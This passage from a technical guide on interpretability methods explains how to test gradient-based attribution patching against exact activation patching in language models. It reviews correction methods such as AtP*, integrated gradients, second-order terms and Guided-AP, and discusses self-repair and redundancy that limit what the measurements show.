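A good test reports the Pearson and Spearman correlations, the slope, sign agreement and top-k recall, because each can look good when another is poor. Sign agreement is the share of components whose estimate and exact effect have the same sign. Its baseline is about 50%, which is what guessing would give. In the ten-component example, the slope is 0.85 and no component with a nonzero effect has the wrong sign. Top-3 recall is 67%, and only this measure directly shows that the estimated top three leaves out one of the three most important components.

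It's better to calculate these statistics separately for each component type, layer and task, because pooling can create a correlation that doesn't exist in any of the groups. Suppose two components in an early layer have exact effects of 1.0 and 1.1 and estimates of 1.1 and 1.0, while two in a late layer have exact effects of 0.1 and 0.2 and estimates of 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation within each layer is −1, but over all four components it is 0.98. The estimates correctly show that the early layer matters more, but they put the components in the wrong order within both layers.

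Averages over prompts need a similar check. Kramár and colleagues measure how much a component's effects offset each other with

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The ratio is 0 if the effect has the same sign on every prompt, and 1 if positive and negative effects cancel completely. When the ratio is high, the exact effects mostly cancel in the average, so the statistics should also include agreement on individual prompts.

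You can put a confidence interval on each statistic by resampling the prompts. With 100 prompts, you would draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the statistic. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. Zhang and Wang used 1,000 resamples, and Zhang and colleagues used 20,000.

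Resampling the components instead would usually make the interval too narrow. All the estimates for one prompt come from the same gradient pass, and an unusual prompt can affect hundreds of components at once. A thousand components measured on five prompts are weaker evidence than they appear. Prompts built from the same template aren't independent either, so resampling whole groups of related prompts is better.

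In Zhang and Wang's tests of a correction, the average error reductions settled after about 10 to 15 prompts, which is a rough guide to how many to use. Top-k recall can take more prompts because it depends on only a few components.

### 6. Bound what the estimates missed

Even if the random sample contains no large effects, some of the components left out may have them. If you decide before sampling what counts as large, you can put an upper limit on the share that do. If 1% of the unmeasured components had large effects, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 checks find none, you can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unmeasured components have large effects. For other sample sizes, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks.

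One percent is still about 143 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, and 27 million neuron positions in the earlier Chinchilla example. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten neurons in the Gemma layer have large effects, you would need to check about 3,700 neurons, a quarter of the layer.

Kramár and colleagues developed a test that limits the size of the missed effects instead of their number. It patches many components at once, so each run provides information about all of them:

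1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, which activation patching will measure individually.
2. Choose a pair of prompts at random. Include each remaining component in a random subset with a small probability *p*, and patch the whole subset at once. Record the change in the metric, and repeat this many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average change in the runs that included it. If effects add up, the other components contribute equally to both averages, so the difference is an estimate of this component's own effect.
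4. Calculate the standard error of the difference, √(*s*₊²/*n*₊ + *s*₋²/*n*₋). Here *s*₊ and *n*₊ are the standard deviation and number of the runs that included the component, and *s*₋ and *n*₋ are those of the runs that left it out.
5. Choose a threshold *θ*, and test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least *θ* in size. The test statistic is *θ* minus the absolute difference, divided by the standard error. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of runs to have different variances, converts this to a p-value.
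6. Take the largest p-value over all components. If it is below 0.05, then with 95% confidence no remaining component has an effect as large as *θ*.
7. Search for the lowest *θ* that passes. This is the bound.

The test doesn't need a further correction for the number of components. The conclusion that every effect is below *θ* requires all of the individual tests to succeed, so having more components makes it harder to reach. (The appendix of the paper describes a search for the largest threshold that passes. This must be a slip, because every threshold above the lowest one passes too.)

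Suppose there are 10,000 runs and *p* is 0.03, so about 300 runs include a given component. If the standard deviation of the changes is 0.5, the standard error is 0.029. A component with a difference of 0.03 then has an upper bound of 0.03 + 1.65 × 0.029, or about 0.08. But the overall bound depends on the component with the highest individual bound. Among 14,336 components with no effect, the largest difference would be around four standard errors by chance, which gives an overall bound of about 0.17. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

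For one pair of prompts, 10,000 runs is not much less than the 14,336 needed to patch every neuron one at a time. The test is much more useful for averages over many prompts, because each run can use a different pair. With 100 pairs, patching every neuron on every pair would take 1.4 million runs. Kramár and colleagues found that, on a set of prompts, the test took substantially less compute than measuring the 1,024 components with the largest estimates on every pair.

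The test's main weakness is that it assumes effects add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the expected difference for a component is its own effect plus *p* times the sum of its interactions with the others. If a component has an effect of 0.5 and its interactions add up to −10, then with *p* = 0.03 it will seem to have an effect of only 0.2, and the bound may be too low. A smaller *p* reduces this bias, but then fewer runs include each component. They used values of 0.01 and 0.03, and found that larger values consistently performed worse when they used the subsets to rank components.

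The t-test also assumes that the average changes follow a roughly normal distribution. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true when they inspected their data, but suggest that resampling the runs may be more reliable. The bound applies to the average effect, so it can't rule out a component that matters a lot on only a few prompts. In the indirect-object task, Kramár and colleagues saw some components that responded to only one name.

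### 7. Decide how to use the estimates

The results support one of three decisions. The acceptable error depends on the claim, so it is best to set the limits before looking at the data. Claiming that one head matters twice as much as another requires much more accurate values than claiming that both are among the top 20.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The ratio approaches 1 for small patches, the slope is close to 1, errors on the top components are small, and the bound on missed effects is low | Use the estimated values |
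| The values are inaccurate, but recall is high and the bound is low | Use the estimates to rank components, and measure the top ones exactly |
| Recall is low, the sample contains large missed effects, or the small-step test fails for an unknown reason | Don't use the estimates |

The middle decision is probably the most common for attention heads on tasks like indirect-object identification, where the estimates find most of the top heads. On factual recall, the estimates can miss more than half of the top heads, so measuring every head makes more sense. This takes one forward pass per head for each pair of prompts, or 1,024 passes on Llama-3.1-8B.

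In the ten-component example, working down the ranking with exact runs would find all three top components after seven runs. Measuring all ten takes only three more, so the ranking saves little. If there were 10,000 components and the missed one were in 70th place, the same approach would save more than 99% of the runs.

Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the test for missed effects if false negatives aren't a big concern. If false positives don't matter either, they suggest sometimes skipping the exact measurements too. For whole layers, they suggest using ordinary activation patching from the start.

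The decision applies only to the model, task, direction and component type you tested. If you change any of these, you need at least a small new sample, and if you change the code, you need another small-step test.

### Can a score flag bad estimates without exact runs?

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that can be calculated before any activation patching:

reliability score = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 × |estimate|)

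This score is the size of the quadratic term in the Taylor expansion as a share of the estimate. It also determines how quickly the ratio in the small-step test moves away from 1. A score of 0.1 suggests an error of about 10% of the estimate, and a score near 1 suggests an error as large as the estimate. The score is undefined when the estimate is zero, in which case Zhang and Wang use a bound on the absolute error or flag the component.

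They tested the score on 3,600 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a component of Pythia-410M (an attention head or an MLP neuron). They counted an estimate as a failure if its relative error was above 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the pairs and caught 89% of the failures, but only 36% of the flagged pairs were failures.

These percentages imply that about 16% of all pairs were failures, or about 160 in a set of 1,000. The score would flag 400 of those 1,000 pairs, of which 144 would be failures and 256 false alarms. Only about 18 of the 600 unflagged pairs would be failures. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is within 50% of the exact effect, but a high score is much weaker evidence of a problem.

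The AUC is a broader measure of the score's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zhang and Wang report 0.70 for Pythia-410M (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.73).

This is lower than the AUC of 0.79 that the threshold results imply for using only the flag and ignoring the score's exact value. If both results come from the same data, the exact values must make the ordering worse, with failures scoring lower than false alarms more often than not among flagged pairs. So it is safer to use the score as a yes-or-no flag than to start with the highest scores and work down.

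Zhang and Wang also divided components into quarters by the length of the patch, and separately by the size of the exact effect. With either division, they report an AUC above 0.97 outside the lowest quarter in every model they evaluated. These results could be consistent with an overall AUC of 0.70 if the score does badly in the lowest quarter, where dividing by a tiny effect or a tiny estimate makes both the relative error and the score unstable. They could also be consistent if typical scores differ between quarters, because the overall AUC compares components from different quarters with each other.

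A researcher can apply only the division by patch length in advance, because the size of the exact effect is unknown until the exact run. On a new model, 0.70 is the more cautious figure to plan with, unless a sample of exact measurements shows that the score does better there.

The score can also miss a saturated softmax. Suppose a head has a direct effect of −0.5, which the approximation gets right, and also acts through the saturated attention weight in the small-step example. The exact effect through that weight is −0.878, but the approximation gives only −0.020. The total estimate is −0.52, while the exact total is −1.38. The quadratic term is −0.079, so the score is 0.15, well below the threshold, even though the estimate misses 62% of the effect. If the head acted only through the saturated weight, the score would be 4.0 and would easily flag the head.

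Even when the score flags the right component, it may greatly understate the error. For head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the false negative described earlier, the score is 1.32, but the actual error is 3.4 times the estimate.

The biggest practical drawback is compute. The Hessian is too large to calculate in full, so Zhang and Wang use a Hessian-vector product. They multiply the gradient by *δ* and then differentiate the result, which gives *Hδ* without calculating *H*. This takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while activation patching measures the exact effect with one forward pass. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the Hessian-vector products one at a time. If a component can be patched directly, measuring the error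 is usually quicker than predicting it with a Hessian-vector product.

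## What can be done when the approximation fails?

You can correct an unreliable estimate or replace it with an exact measurement. Activation patching measures one component exactly with one forward pass per pair of inputs, so a correction saves compute only if it needs fewer passes per component. Some corrections easily do, because they improve all the estimates in a few shared passes. Others need several passes for each component, so activation patching would give the exact answer with less compute.

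Most of the published gains come from tests by the researchers who developed the method. Kramár and colleagues tested their own AtP\*, and Zhang and Wang tested their own second-order correction. Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both Zhang and Wang, tested a third method against that correction.

### Recompute the softmax

AtP\* makes two changes to attribution patching. The first is for queries and keys, whose estimates can be far too small when an attention weight is saturated:

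1. Run the model on both inputs and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. For each patched query or key, recalculate the attention weights exactly, with everything else as it was in the starting run.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

In the earlier example of a saturated softmax, a patch lowers an attention weight from 0.9975 to 0.119. If the metric rises by 1 for each unit of attention weight, the ordinary estimate of the change in the metric is −0.020, while the corrected estimate is −0.878, which is exact. The approximation is still linear after the softmax, so this fix can't correct errors from later layers.

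Each key affects the attention weights of every later position, so recalculating all the weights separately for each key would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching a key changes only one score per query. If the key had weight *p* and its score changes by *d*, its new weight is

*p*′ = *p*e^*d* / (1 − *p* + *p*e^*d*)

and the other weights all change by the same factor. The work then grows only with the square of the prompt's length, as in ordinary attention. Kramár and colleagues put the total for all queries and keys at less than two forward passes.

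### Drop one layer at a time

The second change, GradDrop, addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. It blocks the gradient through one layer, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. A component's score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates divided by *L* − 1, where *L* is the number of layers. The divisor is *L* − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

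The earlier component has a direct effect of +1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.8, so its exact total effect is 0.2. Attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect, putting it at −1.0, so its estimate of the total is zero. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0 and blocking any other gives zero. The GradDrop score is then 1.0/11, or 0.09, which lifts the component from the bottom of the ranking.

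GradDrop is a way to decide what to measure next, and doesn't aim to recover the exact effect. If attribution patching had estimated the indirect effect correctly, the GradDrop score would be (10 × 0.2 + 1.0)/11, or 0.27, which is further from 0.2 than the ordinary estimate. The score also has no sign.

GradDrop also takes one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. For Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, GradDrop without this reuse takes about as much compute as 72 forward passes, enough to measure 72 more components exactly. GradDrop corrected the neuron false negatives described earlier, but Kramár and colleagues found that it helped less on averages over many pairs. They recommend both GradDrop and the softmax fix for a single pair, only the softmax fix for attention components over many pairs, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons over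 many pairs.

Their evidence is about rankings, and they say they have none on how closely effect sizes match. Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, and for pre-activation neurons from 35.2% to 33.8%. But they wrote their own implementation, and they describe it differently from the original method. Their GradDrop suppresses the gradient of components whose activation region changes, and they say the whole method needs no more compute than attribution patching. They also patched head outputs, which come after the softmax, so there was no query or key to correct. Their figures are therefore weak evidence for or against AtP\*.

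Zhang and colleagues used GradDrop to choose which neurons in Gemma-2-9B to measure exactly. On the indirect-object task, the remaining error was 1.286%, compared with 1.292% when they chose by the ordinary estimate. The gains on the other two tasks were similarly small.

### Average the gradient along the patch

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope over the whole patch. Choose *S* points along the way, calculate the gradient at each, and take

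estimate = (1/*S*) × the sum of ∇*M*(*a* + *t*ₛ*δ*) · *δ*

where *t*ₛ is the fraction of the patch completed at point *s*. For a smooth metric, this converges on the exact effect as the number of points grows, because the integral of a slope is the total change. It deals with saturation and with every other kind of smooth curvature.

This guarantee holds only if each component has its own path, with all other components held at their starting values. Most circuit-discovery work uses a version that needs less compute, in which all the components move together along one shared path. Suppose the metric is the product of two components' activations, and each patch moves one of them from 0 to 1. Patching either component alone has no effect, because the other is still zero. On the shared path, each component's gradient equals the other's activation, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The gradient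 averages 0.5, so each component scores 0.5. The scores correctly add up to 1, the effect of patching both, but each is wrong as an estimate of its component's individual effect, which is 0.

The shared path takes *S* forward and *S* backward passes in total, while separate paths take that many for each component. With *S* = 10 and a backward pass counted as two forward passes, separate paths take the equivalent of 30 forward passes per component. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Separate paths are therefore useful for studying where an error comes from, but are a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

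### Add the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected estimate = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

The extra term comes from the same Hessian-vector product as the reliability score. With this term included, the only error left is the remainder, whose bound grows with the cube of the patch's length.

One can split a long patch into *K* equal steps, calculate the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and add up the results. Each step is *K* times shorter, so the bound on its remainder is *K*³ times smaller, and the bound on the total over all *K* steps falls as 1/*K*². Five steps should therefore leave about 4% of the single-step error.

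The table shows the results of both methods on the saturated attention weight, where the exact change is −0.878. The averaged gradient uses the midpoints of equal intervals.

| Points or steps | Averaged gradient | Second-order correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.840 | −0.098 |
| 2 | −1.071 | −1.089 |
| 4 | −0.890 | −0.949 |
| 8 | −0.882 | −0.894 |

One second-order step recovers little of the change, because the slope and curvature are both small at the starting point. The averaged gradient does well with one point, but only by luck. From four steps to eight, the second-order error falls from 0.071 to 0.015, roughly the expected 1/*K*² rate for *K* steps. The averaged gradient's error also falls at this rate with *K* points if they are midpoints, and it doesn't need second derivatives, so the rate is no reason to prefer the second-order correction.

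Zhang and Wang's measurements are consistent with this. They compared five second-order steps with ten gradient points, which take the same number of backward passes, on nine combinations of model and task. The two methods tied on seven, and the second-order correction was better on the other two by less than half a percentage point. The next table gives the average error on the five most important heads, as a share of the range of exact effects.

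| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Averaged gradient | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
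| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | 71.4% |

*GIM is a method that changes the backward pass, covered below.*

The correction works well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 small, a single step moves head 11 in layer 4, the false negative described earlier, from 27th place to 12th. In Pythia-410M, one step makes the estimates much worse, and adding a third-order term doesn't help. Five steps make the error slightly lower than it is without the correction.

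Ranking improves less than error does. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, top-5 recall rises from 70% to 73% with one step and to 83% with five. One step changes the full ranking's Kendall correlation with exact effects by at most 0.015 in the six settings tested.

### Why does so much error remain on factual recall?

For a smooth metric, both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on factual recall they seem to have stopped far from it. Their remaining errors are nearly equal, at 40.7% and 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 64.4% and 63.9% in Pythia-410M. Sharp bends that ten points are too few to catch are an unlikely cause, because the two methods sample the patch at different places, so such bends should give them different errors. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, more points didn't help the averaged gradient, whose error was 17.3% with 10 points and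 18.5% with 35.

This pattern suggests that both methods have nearly converged on a quantity other than the measured effect. The exact runs and the gradient runs may have made slightly different interventions, for example by patching different token positions. If so, much of the 42% to 69% error that Zhang and Wang report for uncorrected estimates on factual recall isn't approximation error, and attribution patching may be more accurate on this task than it appears. Their paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

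You can check your own setup for the same problem by averaging the gradient at 10, 20 and 40 points for a few components. If the result settles on a value other than the exact effect, the cause is a mismatch between the two computations, numerical noise, or a hard switch such as expert routing, and no correction based on curvature will fix it.

### Can the second-order correction be made cheap?

For one component, a single step takes about as much compute as five forward passes. Zhang and Wang describe a much faster version that calculates one Hessian-vector product for all components together, then extracts each component's part from the result. On Pythia-410M, this version takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

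The batched version changes the quantity being estimated. For component *i*, it computes ½ *δ*ᵢᵀ(*Hδ*)ᵢ, which includes the component's own curvature and its interactions with every other component. In the example of two components whose activations are multiplied, neither component has curvature of its own, so the right correction is zero, but the batched version adds 0.5 to each. Zhang and Wang criticise the shared-path version of integrated gradients for the same confusion between joint and individual effects. Their five-step results are so close to those from separate paths that they probably come from the slow, one-at-a-time version. If so, the fast timings don't apply to those results.

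They also propose saving compute by correcting only the components with a high reliability score. On GPT-2 small, they report 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the compute. But the score contains *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, which is the correction apart from a factor of ½, so scoring every component already requires computing every correction. Their recommended threshold of 0.3 is also too high to catch most of the error. In three models, it flags 7% to 19% of components, and correcting those lowers the median error by only 10% to 30%.

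Exact patching is usually a better choice than a second-order correction of individual components. The correction reduces the median error from 45% to 14% for whole residual streams in Pythia-410M, and from 46% to 16% for MLP layer outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a model has so few of these that patching them all exactly is quick. The correction hardly changes the error for post-activation neurons, which are too numerous to patch exactly.

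### Change the rules of the backward pass

Another group of methods keeps the single backward pass but replaces the true derivative of some operations with a different coefficient. The simplest treats the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant, which Nanda recommended for whole residual streams. In the earlier example, the exact effect of replacing the stream (1, 0) with (0, 1) is 2, while the estimate with the true derivative is 1. Treating the divisor as a constant gives the correct value of 2, because the two streams have the same length. But if a patch only lengthens the stream, to (1.1, 0), the exact effect is zero and the constant-divisor estimate is −0.1. Kramár and colleagues expect the change to help with residual streams, but leave a proper test to future work.

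Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced relevance patching, or RelP, in 2025. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. That method works backward from the output, dividing it among the components of each earlier layer under rules designed to keep the total constant. One common rule for an activation function *f* replaces its slope at input *z* with *f*(*z*)/*z*, so that the coefficient times the input equals the output.

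Whether replacing the gradient with the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z* improves the approximation depends on the value the patch gives the input. If *f*(0) is zero, the ratio is exact for a patch that sets the input to zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be exact for other patches. For GELU at *z* = 1, the slope is 1.083 and the ratio is 0.841. Moving the input to 0 changes the output by −0.841, which the ratio predicts exactly, while the slope predicts −1.083. Moving the input to 2 changes the output by +1.113, which is much closer to the slope's prediction of +1.083 than to the ratio's +0.841.

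Zhang and Wang credit RelP with more faithful circuits, but leave it out of their comparison because it scores a different type of component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the scores from RelP and the shared-path version of integrated gradients on the same example have an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Two sets of scores that correlate this weakly can't both have a rank correlation above about 0.82 with the same exact effects. So at least one of the methods must be a mediocre guide to individual effects, but you can't tell which without exact measurements.

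GIM, a 2025 method from Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass through softmax to correct for the redistribution of attention weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.495 to each of two copies of a name and 0.01 to something irrelevant, and the metric is the total weight on the name. Removing one copy moves nearly all of its weight to the other, so the metric falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, but removing both reduces it to zero. An ordinary gradient gives each copy a score near zero. GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents this compensation, so both copies can score highly.

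But the exact effect of removing one copy is about −0.01. If GIM gives that copy a large score, the score may be useful for finding a circuit, but it is wrong as an estimate of what activation patching measures. This would explain why GIM did so badly in Zhang and Wang's tests. It increased the error on the top five heads in 12 of 13 settings. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the error rose from 18% to 55%. GIM also lowered the recall of top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to improve circuit quality, so these results don't count against it for that purpose.

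In another of their tests, GIM lowered the estimates' average error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% on 20 prompts. As with the uncorrected estimates, a low average error over all heads is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the few heads that matter.

### Measure a few components and shift the rest

Zhang and colleagues use exact measurements to correct the estimates for components they haven't measured. Their method, Guided-AP, finds the median error in the small sample described earlier, which is drawn from across the whole ranking, and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

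This works if most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Adding the median, 0.02, to their estimates reduces the total error from 0.28 to 0.20. Adding the mean, 0.056, would increase it to 0.29, because the one large error raises the mean above the other four. In Gemma-2-9B, using the mean instead of the median cut the gain on the indirect-object task from 17% to 5%.

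The relevant baseline for Guided-AP is spending the same time on exact measurements where the estimates are largest. Against this baseline, Guided-AP's average error in Gemma-2-9B was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 11% to 24% lower. The indirect-object result in Qwen3-32B comes from only 10 groups of prompts.

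These percentages apply to errors that were already small. The next table gives the relative error and the time per layer for 30 groups of prompts on Gemma-2-9B. The derivative-based methods corrected the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Indirect object: error | Time | Factual recall: error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 s | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 s | 1.73% | 1.3 s |
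| Second-order correction, one step | 1.32% | 19 s | 1.76% | 19 s |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 1.31% | 169 s | 1.76% | 169 s |
| Averaged gradient, eight points | 1.31% | 147 s | 1.76% | 147 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s | 1.23% | 1.3 s |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 s | 0% | 53 s |

Correcting 256 neurons in five second-order steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The developers reported this result against their own earlier method, but it also favours their newer one. The gap is large, although the times depend on hardware and on how well each method runs in batches.

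How much Guided-AP helps depends on the task and the accuracy you need. On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP took about 2 seconds per layer to reach an average error of 1%, while exact measurements alone took 16. On subject–verb agreement, exact measurements alone were faster, reaching 1% in 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP didn't reach 1% at its fixed budget. If you only want the ten most important neurons, both approaches find nearly all of them, so Guided-AP adds little.

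### Why can't you learn the correction from the top of the ranking?

Skipping the sample and using the errors of the top components, which a researcher measures anyway, made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. The Taylor expansion suggests this is because components at the top of the ranking tend to have longer patches or steeper gradients, and errors grow quickly with the length of the patch. If the typical error is 0.05 at the top and 0.002 elsewhere, adding 0.05 to the other 14,000 estimates makes their errors about 24 times as large.

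The same problem can arise when a correction is learned from earlier prompts. In a second version of Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads over 50 groups of prompts. They then added each measured head's average error to that head's average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, it increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 52%. It made no clear difference on the same task in Qwen3-8B, or on subject–verb agreement in either model.

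The researchers chose which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of their estimates, so they often measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Suppose a head's estimate is large on one prompt in five, with an error of −0.5 there and +0.1 on the other four. Its average error over all prompts is −0.02. If you measure it only on the first kind of prompt, you learn a correction of −0.5, and subtracting that from every estimate changes the average error to +0.48. Zhang and colleagues show that a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. They consider this selection a likely reason for the failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid the selection problem.

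The measurements also take compute. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it becomes worthwhile after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. A variant that uses the earlier errors to choose which heads to measure needs even more prompts. At 100 prompts, using the same compute to measure the largest estimates exactly was better in every setting.

Tests of a correction can miss errors in a similar way, so a fair test needs to measure error both on the heads with the largest exact effects and over all heads. Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers only the five heads with the largest exact effects, so it can't detect false positives. A method could estimate those five perfectly and have an error of zero while giving 100 unimportant heads even larger scores. The median error over all heads, in turn, can hide errors on the most important ones. In Gemma-2-2B, one second-order step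 reduces that median by 90% but reduces the error on the top five heads in factual recall by only 17%.

### When is exact measurement the better choice?

The compute figures below count a backward pass as two forward passes. *S* is the number of gradient points, and *K* is the number of second-order steps.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost per pair of inputs | When to measure exactly instead |
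|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the softmax | Saturated attention weights, for queries and keys | Less than two extra forward passes in total | When there are only a few queries and keys to test |
| Drop one layer at a time | Cancellation on a single pair | Up to two forward passes per layer in total | When that compute would cover the rest of your shortlist |
| Averaged gradient, separate paths | Any smooth curvature | 3*S* forward passes per component | Almost always, since one forward pass gives the exact effect |
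| Averaged gradient, shared path | Curvature when all components change together | 3*S* forward passes in total | When you need the effects of individual components |
| Second-order correction, one component at a time | Curvature, if each step is short | About 5*K* forward passes per component | Almost always, for the same reason |
| Constant normalization, RelP, GIM | Distortion from normalization, softmax or activation functions | About the same as attribution patching | When you need effect sizes and haven't tested the method on your model |
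| Guided-AP on one pair | Errors with the same sign across components | 256 exact measurements per layer, as tested | When you need only the top components, or a few measurements already reach your target |
| Guided-AP over many prompts | Errors that recur for the same component | 1,600 exact measurements in advance, as tested | When you have fewer than several hundred prompts |

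## If the two agree, is the explanation right?

Suppose attribution patching passes every test on a new model, and a researcher uses it to find a circuit. The resulting explanation depends on three claims:

1. The estimates match the exact effects.
2. A component's exact effect measures its importance to the behaviour.
3. The components with the largest effects can produce the behaviour together.

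Agreement between the approximate and exact methods supports only the claim that the approximation is accurate. The explanation can still be wrong, because the exact result may itself be misleading. For example, components that matter individually may not be enough to reproduce the model's behavior when everything else is corrupted.

### Importance depends on the experiment

In GPT-2 small, head 10 in layer 11 lowers the logit of the right name on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda tested whether activation patching would find this head. They swapped one name for another and counted a head as important if its average effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Patching found the head when they measured the effect on the logit difference, but missed it when they used the probability of the right name.

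The probability metric could barely detect a harmful head. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a head had to score below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean, to be detected as harmful. But the corrupted run gave the original name a probability of only 0.03 on average, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score below about −0.03. This head scored −0.022, so the exact method missed it, and an approximation that matched that score perfectly would miss it too.

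The choice of word to corrupt matters as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, activation patching found at most one of the three name mover heads with either of these metrics. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant found all three. They attribute this to each corruption tracing different information through the model.

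In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, changing only the metric reversed which token position looked more important. With noise as the corruption, the total effect of the MLP layers at the subject's last token was 1.74 times their total effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, the weights on the two names are 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend corrupting prompts by swapping words and measuring the logit difference where possible.

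### Later components can compensate

Activation patching measures what happens after the rest of the network has responded to the patch. If later components compensate for the change, which is called self-repair, a component can contribute a lot and still have a small exact effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

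Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The exact effect, 0.2, correctly measures what replacing the head does, but it is only 40% of the head's direct contribution.

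They found self-repair on ordinary training text in several model families, mostly among heads in later layers. It was rarely complete, and for a single head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so replacing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

Normalization produces part of the compensation without any backup component. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and normalization then scales up what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5 directly. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If normalization scales this up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, so it drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

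Other heads account for some of the remaining self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies the indirect-object task with all three name movers removed. It attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the right name's score, including the head that the probability metric missed. The score can rise simply because these heads lower it less than before.

Self-repair also causes the false positives described earlier, in which a backup head has a large estimate but a small exact effect. Nanda argues that these are in some ways an advantage, because the estimate reveals a redundant head that exact measurement would miss. But the estimate may have the wrong sign, so it is better to treat it as a reason to investigate the head than as a measure of what the head does.

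### When either of two components is enough

Redundancy can hide a component completely, even if the approximation is perfect. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when components A and B are on and 0 when they are off, and suppose that either is enough for the behaviour:

*M* = *a* + *b* − *ab*

The metric is 1 if at least one component is on and 0 if both are off.

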